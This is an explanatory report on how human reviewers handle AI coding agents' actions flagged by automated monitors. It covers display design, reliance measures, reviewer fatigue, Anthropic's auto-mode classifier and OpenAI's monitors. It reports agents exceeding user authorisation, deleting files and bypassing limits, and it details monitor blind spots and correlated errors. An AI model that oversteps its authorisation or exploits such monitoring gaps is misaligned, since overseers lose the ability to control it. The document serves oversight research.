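# Showing human reviewers when automated monitors disagree: effects on their decisions

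## What reviewers can be shown, and how their decisions are measured

AI agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks on a computer. They run commands, edit files and send messages, often for long stretches without a person watching. Companies that use them have begun to monitor them with other automated systems, which pass suspicious cases to a person. OpenAI does this with its own coding agents. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that examined an agent's work after the session ended and sent suspicious cases for human review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal states), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

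When several automated monitors check an agent's action, someone has to decide how much of their output the reviewer sees. Most of the relevant research is on people who take AI advice on ordinary predictions, or on radiologists, nurses and pilots who work with automated warnings. Its terms and measures apply fairly well to agents, and a single flagged action is enough to introduce them.

### One request, three monitors

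Suppose a coding agent is tidying a software project and asks to delete a directory. In a real case, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mistakenly deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the agent's handling of junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear inside another.

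In the invented case, three monitors check the request before it runs. A monitor is an automated system that evaluates another system's action or output and reports a verdict or a score. Here, each monitor scores the deletion from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous), and a score above its threshold of 0.5 produces a flag, a verdict that the action needs attention. The first monitor compares the deletion with what the user asked for and gives it 0.6. The second scans the directory, detects a link to a folder outside the project and gives 0.9. The third checks the agent's stated reasoning and gives 0.1. The first two therefore flag the deletion, and the third does not. The reviewer, the person who decides what happens to the action, can approve it, block it or investigate further.

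The people who run the monitors choose the threshold for flagging an action. If they lower it, a monitor catches more of the dangerous actions but also flags more harmless ones. A score of 0.9 from one monitor may not mean the same as 0.9 from another. A reviewer can read a score as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the actions with a score of 0.9 are dangerous.

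Monitors disagree when they give different verdicts or widely different scores on the same case. Agreement can also mislead, because monitors that run on the same underlying model may make correlated errors, that is, mistakes on the same cases.

### What the screen can show

The designer of the review screen has at least six options for this request.

- The screen can give one verdict, "flagged", by majority vote. The reviewer has nothing to interpret, and voting has a good record: Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, note that simple aggregation of opinions usually beats people who choose among them.
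- It can give a combined score, one number computed from all the monitors with their separate outputs hidden. The average here is 0.53. The same argument supports it, and the reviewer can also tell a borderline case from an extreme one.
- A per-monitor display shows 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1 side by side. A reviewer who knows that only the second monitor looks inside directories can give it more weight. Some professionals want this. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite practitioners who work with diagnostic AI that combines several kinds of data, and who asked to see the evidence from each kind so that they could apply their own expertise to it.
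- The screen can carry only a notice that the monitors disagree. This tells the reviewer to look harder and supplies no number to lean on.
- The scores can stay behind a button until the reviewer asks for them. A reviewer who is already sure saves time, and one in doubt can still get help.
- The scores can appear after the reviewer has recorded a judgment, which the reviewer may then revise. The first judgment is free of the monitors' influence.

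Designers can mix these. For example, Mishra and colleagues suggest revealing the separate assessments only when they conflict, because visible agreement made participants in their experiment follow the system more often, whether or not it was right.

A combined score hides disagreement between monitors. In the deletion case, the average is 0.53, although one monitor detected something specific and another detected nothing. Scores of 0.51, 0.53 and 0.55 have the same average but indicate mild uncertainty from all three monitors. A reviewer who sees each monitor's score in the deletion case at least has a reason to ask what the second monitor detected. How much the split should raise the reviewer's estimate of the danger depends on how often each monitor errs and whether they err together.

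### Display and routing

Disagreement between monitors can affect a reviewer's work even if the reviewer never sees it. Routing is the use of scores or disagreement to choose which cases a person reviews. One company might send reviewers every action on which its monitors disagree but show them no scores, while another might send a random sample and show everything. Mishra and colleagues point out that machine-learning systems already use conflict between their components to reweight inputs, abstain or route a case, without showing the user that conflict. Arbitration comes later, when earlier readers of a case disagree and another person or a panel makes the decision.

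Studies are hard to interpret when they don't separate the effect of display (what reviewers see) from the effect of routing (which cases they get). If a company sends reviewers the cases on which monitors disagree, it fills the queue with difficult cases, and reviewers will probably make more mistakes per case than they would on a random sample, even with an identical screen. A fair comparison of two displays must use the same cases for both.

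### Automation bias, anchoring and alert fatigue

Three well-known weaknesses of human judgment come up whenever people work with automated warnings.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Reviewers show this bias if they see "no flag" and approve the deletion without opening the directory, or if they block the deletion only because they see "flagged". Blocking it may well be the right decision, so the bias is hard to detect from results.

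Anchoring pulls a person's judgment towards a value they saw beforehand, and it can do so even when they look at the evidence. For example, two reviewers might inspect the same directory with equal care, but the one who first saw a score of 0.9 puts the danger at 70% while the one who first saw 0.1 puts it at 30%. Withholding the scores until the reviewer has judged removes this anchor, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may anchor their second decision on their own first guess.

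Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after many false or unimportant ones. For example, a reviewer might see forty flags on deletions of temporary folders that nobody needed, then approve the forty-first deletion within a second, even though it removes the only copy of a dataset.

A display that reduces one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a majority verdict reduces the number of alerts by suppressing flags that only one monitor raises, but it also gives the reviewer a single authoritative cue and less reason to investigate.

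### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure is accuracy, the fraction of decisions that are correct. Calculating it requires knowing which decisions were correct. Experimenters choose cases with known answers, but a company that reviews agents often has to investigate afterwards, and it may never find out whether a reviewer was right to block an action.

Accuracy does not show how a person reached their decisions, because they can be correct either by following correct advice or by overriding wrong advice. Researchers therefore record whether the person followed or overrode the advice and whether the advice was right, which gives the four outcomes that Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish. Overreliance is following automated advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Schoeffer and colleagues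 treat trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a reviewer short of time may follow a monitor they distrust.

How often people follow a system's suggestions is a poor guide to whether they rely on it appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives the example of users who perform well by accepting everything an accurate system suggests, although they are merely complying.

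With several advisers, it is less clear what counts as following advice, because when monitors disagree, any decision goes against at least one of them. Tsuchiya and Baba, whose participants saw up to five AI advisers, counted a decision as reliance if it matched the majority. For flagged actions, the natural standard is whether the decision matches the monitors' combined verdict. A study can apply this standard even to reviewers who do not see that verdict.

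Rates also depend on the denominator. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. It reported that the AI misled people in 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer, and that people missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help. These are percentages of different sets of cases, so by themselves they do not show which error happened more often.

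Simple counts of following have another weakness. If a reviewer would have blocked the deletion anyway, agreement with the flag is no evidence of reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this criticism of measures that only compare the final decision with the AI's output. The usual remedy comes from older research on human advice. In the judge-advisor framework, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it; in the common experimental form the judge answers first, then sees the advice and answers again. The cases in which the first answer and the advice differ can then end in four ways, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out:

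- the person starts right, the advice is wrong, and the person keeps the right answer;
- the person starts right, the advice is wrong, and the person switches to the wrong answer (overreliance);
- the person starts wrong, the advice is right, and the person switches to the right answer;
- the person starts wrong, the advice is right, and the person keeps the wrong answer (underreliance).

Tsuchiya and Baba use two rates based on these outcomes. Relative positive AI reliance is how often people switch when their first answer is wrong and the advice is correct. Relative positive self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it is correct and the advice is wrong. If a new display raises the first rate and lowers the second, people may simply have become more willing to switch.

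The two-step procedure is artificial for many jobs because, as Schoeffer and colleagues observe, people in real workplaces often don't make an independent decision before receiving the AI's recommendation. Asking for one lets a study measure reliance more cleanly, but it also changes the task, since having to commit to an answer may make reviewers look more carefully.

### Following more and discriminating better

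Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice, which differs from how often a person follows advice. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which accuracy varies widely while the rate of following stays the same. An AI system is right on seven of ten decisions, and a person follows it on seven of ten. If the person follows exactly the seven correct recommendations, accuracy is 100%. If the person follows all three wrong ones and overrides three correct ones, accuracy is 40%.

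The reverse also holds and matters more for judging displays. The invented figures below describe reviewers using three different screens on the same 100 actions. The monitors' combined verdict is right on 80 actions and wrong on 20.

| | Screen A | Screen B | Screen C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a correct verdict | 48 | 72 | 64 |
| Overrides a correct verdict | 32 | 8 | 16 |
| Follows a wrong verdict | 12 | 18 | 10 |
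| Overrides a wrong verdict | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 56 | 74 | 74 |
| Share of correct verdicts followed | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| Share of wrong verdicts followed | 60% | 90% | 50% |

Screen B raises reviewers' accuracy from 56% to 74%, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether they can tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. They follow both at the same rate, so they are no better at telling them apart than reviewers with Screen A. Their accuracy is higher because they follow more verdicts, and most verdicts are correct. Reviewers with Screen C are just as accurate, but they do distinguish between the two, following 80% of the correct verdicts and only half of the wrong ones.

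Schoeffer and colleagues derive the general rule. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right and *f* the share that a person follows, and suppose the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. The person is correct after following right advice, which happens with probability *fp*, or after overriding wrong advice, which happens with probability (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*). Expected accuracy is the sum:

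accuracy = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) × *f*

When *p* is 0.8, following the advice ten percentage points more often raises accuracy by six points. Someone who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice can at most match the advice's accuracy on average, by following all of it.

Even the reviewers with Screen C are less accurate than the monitors' own 80%, because they override 16 correct verdicts and only 10 wrong ones. The company would get more correct decisions without them. But accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. If most of the wrong verdicts are all-clears for destructive deletions, a reviewer who stops ten of them is much more useful than one who stops two, even if stopping them means some needless blocks.

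The rule reverses when *p*, the share of cases reaching the reviewer in which the verdict is right, is below one half. This can easily happen with flagged actions. Monitors may be right about 99% of an agent's actions, because nearly all are harmless, even though only 20 of every 100 flagged actions are dangerous. If reviewers who cannot tell right flags from wrong ones go from following 60% of them to following 90%, their accuracy drops from 44% to 26%. A display that makes reviewers follow advice more often will therefore look good in an experiment where the advice is mostly right, but could do harm in a queue full of false alarms.

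Comparing the last two rows of the table is the simplest way to check for discrimination. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) goes further and calculates how much each kind of failure worsens decisions. It defines reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's advice when it differs from their own judgment. It then compares the person with a hypothetical decision-maker who uses the same information perfectly.

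In an invented example of 100 actions, the reviewer alone would be right on 60 and the combined verdict on 70. They agree on 50 actions, and both are right on 40 of those. They disagree on the other 50, where the verdict is right on 30 and the reviewer on 20. In 30 of the disagreements, the directory contains a visible link to an outside folder, and the verdict is right on 24. In the 20 without a link, the verdict is right on only 6 and the reviewer on 14. In disagreements, the ideal decision-maker follows the verdict when there is a link and the reviewer's own judgment when there is none, and so gets 40 + 24 + 14 = 78 of the 100 actions right.

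Now suppose the actual reviewer takes the verdict in 40 of the 50 disputes and ignores links. The expected total is 68. An ideal decision-maker who also had to take the verdict in 40 disputes would choose the best 40 and get 74. Of the ten decisions lost relative to the maximum of 78, four come from following the verdict too often and six from poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the two judgments could add to the better of them alone, here 78 − 70 = 8, which gives losses of 0.5 and 0.75.

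The split matters for the remedy because an instruction to follow the monitors less would make this reviewer worse. If the reviewer took the verdict in 30 disputes, still without regard to links, the expected total would fall to 66. The reviewer has to notice the links, and a per-monitor display would help only if the second monitor's score of 0.9 led the reviewer to inspect the directory.

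## How flagged actions of AI agents reach a person in 2026

A per-monitor display can help only with actions that a person reviews, and software now allows or blocks many of a coding agent's actions without asking anyone. A person may see the others in an approval prompt before they run, during the session when a monitor pauses it, or only afterwards, when a security team opens a flagged transcript. The timing limits what the reviewer can achieve. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the agent can do next.

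### From a command to an approval prompt

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked its user for approval before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026 the company switched new sessions on most individual and team plans to "auto mode", as it announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A classifier now answers most of the questions that the user used to answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out the steps:

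1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do commands that the user has already allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that permits every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the developer can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Its first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs.
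4. If the first stage blocks the action, a second stage gets the same input with an instruction to reason carefully, and its decision stands.
5. A block goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually tries something safer or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user interface, it stops.

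The directory deletion in the earlier example would normally be a shell command, so it would reach the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive one could not sway the decision, and removed the output because it may contain planted instructions. As a result, if the link to an outside folder appeared only in a directory listing, the classifier would have no information about it. Anthropic has since added some context, such as the state of the user's uncommitted work before a command that could discard it.

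Anthropic describes the classifier's input in detail but does not specify, in either article, what information from the classifier appears with an approval prompt when control returns to the user. The user may or may not see the reason for the earlier blocks, or learn that the first stage blocked an action the second allowed.

### When the two stages disagree

Anthropic's error rates allow a rough estimate of how often the two stages disagree and how useful their disagreement is. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But of 52 real actions Anthropic had collected in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%.

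Suppose that 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones reach the classifier. At those rates they would divide as follows.

| | Harmless actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages block | 40 | about 8 |
| First stage blocks, second allows | 810 | about 1 |
| First stage allows | 9,150 | fewer than 1 |

If the company sent a person every action on which the stages disagreed, that person would review about 811 actions for each dangerous one. Reviewing the actions that both stages block would be a much better use of the person's time, since about one in six is dangerous. The figures for dangerous actions are rough because they rest on only 52 cases. The two stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt. Monitors that examine different evidence could disagree less often, or for better reasons.

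### How carefully people answer the prompts

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; it had earlier given a figure of 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The 97% is by itself weak evidence of carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands.

Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to take part in a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

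The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands each blocked that the other allowed, which is enough to work out how many both blocked and how many both allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A system that stopped a command when either the classifier or the tester objected would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were therefore also harder for people to catch, so the errors of the monitor and its human backup were correlated.

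The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That fits alert fatigue, which researchers have studied for much longer in hospitals. But Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

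The testers were not protecting their own files, and people who were might check more carefully. Anthropic published the result in support of a product decision, and the experiment did not measure how many harmless commands the testers would have blocked. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these limitations to explain easily.

Real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

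Many users also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A tiring display can therefore reduce how many actions reach users for review, as well as how much attention they give them.

The experiment compared people with a classifier but did not test whether seeing the classifier's verdict changed people's decisions. It also does not show whether testers would have caught more if the prompt had warned them that one stage had flagged the action and the other had not.

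### Monitoring inside the company

A company that runs agents on its own systems can send flagged cases to specialists instead of the user. OpenAI's earlier system checked its coding agents' work after each session, using the full record of the conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. LLMBase reports that two OpenAI teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response, investigated what it flagged. About 1,000 conversations produced moderate-severity alerts that needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported themselves, but this doesn't show how often it missed problems that employees hadn't noticed.

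By July 2026 OpenAI had added a monitor that can intervene while the agent works. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the change by describing an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Some of the model's steps looked acceptable individually but added up to something nobody would have approved, so the monitor follows the whole session. If it detects signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, it can pause the work and alert the user, who inspects the actions and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

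OpenAI tested the system by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI does not report how often users were right to resume a paused session, or whether the alert includes a score or a reason. For the October layered system, it lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic.

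A user asked to review a flagged action knows what the agent was supposed to do but wants the work finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current products make one person pursue a goal and oversee the system at the same time. A security team doesn't have this conflict, but it must work out what the user intended from the record. Seeing each monitor's score separately might help the team more than the user, because its members see many cases and could learn what each monitor tends to get wrong.

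### Whether reviewers agree on what is risky

The measures of accuracy and reliance in the previous section assume that each action has a right answer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, questions this assumption for agents' actions. Turan assembled 125 actions by coding agents, weighted towards hard cases. They include 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a software package, and 23 whose commands disguise their effects. Turan labelled 42 of the 125 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should be blocked.

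Three reviewers then labelled the same actions, and their agreement came to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *P*ₑ the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is very common. In Jarmak's example, two graders mark 100 pieces of work. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on the other 10, so they agree on 90%. But each grader passes 90 pieces, and if they gave out those passes at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. Reviewers who approve 97% of prompts could likewise agree almost all the time without showing that they can recognise the same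 dangers.

Fleiss' version handles more than two reviewers by averaging agreement over all pairs and calculating chance agreement from how often the whole group uses each label. For example, if Turan's three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that pairs agreed on about 68% of actions on average.

Turan's reviewers were a language model playing three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Kappa was 0.71 between the cautious and compliance personas, but only 0.42 and 0.47 between each of them and the pragmatic one. The personas were meant to differ in risk tolerance, so some disagreement was built in, and the figure of 0.52 is not an estimate of how often human reviewers would disagree. The results do show that a difference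 in risk tolerance alone can produce a lot of disagreement about the same commands.

Monitors can disagree for two reasons. One monitor may have detected a fact that another missed, such as the link to an outside folder, which the reviewer can check. Or the monitors may apply different standards to the same facts, in which case examining the directory more closely will not settle the disagreement, and the company has to decide how much risk it accepts. If the review screen shows only the scores, 0.9 and 0.1, the reviewer cannot tell from them which of these has happened.

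### How many cases a reviewer can handle

Turan also modelled what happens when a guard, a monitor that either allows an action or sends it to a person, sends more cases than the person can handle. The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those at or above a threshold. The first calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right and penalises missing an action that should be blocked 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. Under these assumptions, the policy with the lowest penalty is to escalate almost everything.

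In a second calculation the reviewer tires. The probability *r* that the reviewer stops a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of cases already reviewed, and on a capacity *C*:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases. The share of dangerous actions the reviewer stops then falls to half by the 50th case and to a minimum of 20% from the 65th. The best escalation rate is therefore an intermediate one, since escalating too few actions lets the guard's own mistakes through, while escalating too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions later in the queue.

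| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan did not test this on people, acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed curve, and proposes a human study to replace it. Anthropic's experiment suggests how far off the curve might be. Its testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, fewer than the 20% that Turan's simulated reviewer catches when fully exhausted. The testers were busy coding and had no reason to expect a dangerous prompt, so a dedicated reviewer should do better. But if fresh reviewers miss most dangers, a shorter queue will not be enough, and the prompt must also give them a reason to look.

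What happens to a flagged action while it waits matters as much as the number of flags. In Turan's model, a tired reviewer's approval lets the action run. Auto mode blocks a flagged action first, and the agent may then find a safer route without asking the user, so some flags need none of the user's attention. However, the agent sometimes has to work around a needless block. Reviewers' limited capacity also becomes a bigger problem as the number of agents grows. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the failures organisations should plan for.

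### Keeping reviewers alert and testing them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. They draw on an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators lose practice and lose track of the situation as a system takes over more of the work, and are least prepared when they have to step in. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from general use of AI, so applying it to agent review is partly an inference.

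The proposed remedies involve both the developers of agents and the organisations that deploy them. Developers should add friction at well-chosen points, so that reviewers have to think before important approvals, and design screens that help people regain an overview during and after the agent's work. Organisations should train reviewers to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them, and give them enough hands-on work to keep their skills. A display of each monitor's result would fit this proposal better if it appeared only when monitors disagree about something consequential, since showing it on every routine command would be a poor use of friction.

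Dangerous actions are so rare that it is hard to tell from ordinary traffic whether any such measure works. Jarmak gives the example of a sample of 100 items with two defects, where missing one defect lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A company can avoid this problem by seeding the queue with cases whose right answer it knows, as Anthropic did with its testers. Twenty planted cases per reviewer would still give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches half of such cases on average would catch between 6 and 14 of the 20 about 96% of the time, so results for a whole team are more useful than individual rankings.

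Seeding could also show whether reviewers decide better with a combined score or with separate scores. A company could plant the same dangerous commands in two groups' queues and give each group a different display. It would also need to plant harmless commands with misleading flags, because otherwise the test would favor whichever display made people block more. The planted cases must also resemble real ones. Anthropic's were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones might have produced an even lower catch rate.

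### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. An agent that screens job applicants may qualify, while one that tidies a software project usually does not. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, intervene in the system's operation, and interpret, disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also stay alert to automation bias and overreliance.

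None of these duties requires a particular screen, though a reviewer who sees only the word "flagged" has little output to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether a person can do it at every decision. Anthropic's testers could block any command, but after fifty prompts they let about 95% of dangerous commands through.

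## What three monitors' votes are worth: a worked example

When two of three monitors flag an action, how worried the reviewer should be depends on how common harmful actions are, how often each monitor errs, and whether the monitors err on the same cases. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these three factors. The example below uses invented monitors and figures.

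### From prior odds to a chance of harm

Suppose three monitors check a set of actions, 5% of which are harmful. Each monitor flags 80% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones. The monitors are independent, meaning that among harmful actions, one monitor's verdict does not help predict another's, and the same is true among harmless actions.

The calculation is simplest in odds. A 5% chance of harm means odds of 1 to 19, or one harmful action for every nineteen harmless ones. These are the prior odds. Each verdict multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is how often that verdict occurs among harmful actions divided by how often it occurs among harmless ones. The ratio for a flag is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, and the ratio for a verdict of "no flag" is 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. With one likelihood ratio *L* for each monitor,

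odds of harm = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

Two flags and one "no flag" give odds of 1/19 × 8 × 8 × 0.22, or about 0.75. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, here 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%.

| Monitors that flag the action | Odds of harm | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 26.9 | 96% |
| Two | 0.75 | 43% |
| One | 0.021 | 2% |
| None | 0.0006 | 0.06% |

Showing reviewers the number of flags, rather than only the majority verdict "flagged", lets them distinguish a 96% chance of harm from a 43% chance. They don't need to know which monitors raised the flags, because these monitors are equally good.

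The base rate of harmful actions matters as much as the votes. If only one action in a thousand were harmful, an action flagged by all three monitors would have a 34% chance of being harmful.

### Copies and unequal monitors

Now suppose the three monitors are copies of one another, with the same model, instructions and input. If one flags an action, the other two will too, so their flags add no information. The odds of harm are then 1/19 × 8, which is only a 30% chance, even though the reviewer sees the same screen as in the 96% case.

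Monitors can also differ in quality. Suppose monitor A catches 95% of harmful actions and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones, while B and C each catch 60% and falsely flag 30%. A flag from B or C only doubles the odds that an action is harmful, while a flag from A multiplies them by 95.

| Verdicts | Majority verdict | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A and B flag, C does not | Flagged | 85% |
| Only A flags | Not flagged | 62% |
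| B and C flag, A does not | Flagged | 1% |

A screen that showed only "two of three monitors flagged this" would look the same whether the chance of harm was 85% or 1%. The chance of harm averages 21% across all such votes, which is too low for the first case and too high for the second.

Majority voting also does worse than using the good monitor, A, alone. Out of 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, majority voting would send 130 to the reviewer and miss about nine harmful ones. Reviewing only the actions A flags would take 57 reviews and miss two or three harmful ones.

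Knowing which monitor flagged an action is therefore valuable, but the reviewer need not be the one who uses that knowledge. A formula that multiplies the right likelihood ratios gives 85% in one case and 1% in the other, and a screen could show that single number.

### How many actions each rule sends to a person

A company must also decide how many monitors need to flag an action before it goes to a person. With the three equal, independent monitors and a reviewer who recognises every harmful action they see, 1,000 actions would divide as follows.

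| Rule for sending an action to review | Reviews | Harmful actions reviewed | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 307 | 49.6 | 0.4 |
| At least two flags | 71 | 44.8 | 5.2 |
| All three flags | 27 | 25.6 | 24.4 |

Lowering the review threshold from two flags to one adds 236 reviews and catches 4.8 more harmful actions, or about 49 extra reviews for each additional harmful action caught. That may be worthwhile if the harm is a deleted database and a review takes a few seconds.

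But assuming a perfect reviewer is unrealistic. The one-flag rule would stop fewer harmful actions than the two-flag rule if its longer queue lowered the share that the reviewer recognises by more than about a tenth, say from 90% to 80%. Anthropic's testers showed a much larger decline within a session, though fatigue may not explain all of it. A company can soften the trade-off by sorting the queue so that the reviewer sees actions with three flags first and those with one flag last.

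If the monitors are copies of one another, the choice of rule makes no difference, because all three rules send the same 135 actions to review and miss the same ten harmful ones.

### Correlated errors between language models

Real monitors' votes usually fall somewhere between independent and identical. The closest measurements come from studies in which language models judged texts or answered exam questions. None of these studies had models flag agents' actions, but judging another model's output is a similar task.

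Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independence predicts 99.99%. Some pairs were ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when any model dissented, but people tend to treat agreement as proof.

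Kohli summarises the loss as an effective number of votes. If *n* models have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors,

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Newer and more accurate models still tend to make errors together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes.

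A simple model gives the chance of harm after three flags, which the effective number of votes alone does not. The model assumes that the three monitors vote identically on a fraction *ρ* of actions and independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then *ρ* among harmful actions and also among harmless ones. The chance of harm after three flags is 59% when *ρ* is 0.2 and 39% when it is 0.56. The original estimate of 96% assumed that the monitors were always independent, in which case all three would flag a harmless action only once in 1,000 times. Because monitors that vote identically would do so once in ten times, even occasional duplication produces most of the unanimous false alarms.

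Buying monitors from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Hossain and colleagues' study, leading models from different companies had about the same correlation (0.42) as three models from Google (0.40). The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's study all came from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that more accurate ones shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, where errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

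Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation much more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but accuracy did not always improve. On general questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a dataset built for safety training, where the leading models did much worse, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

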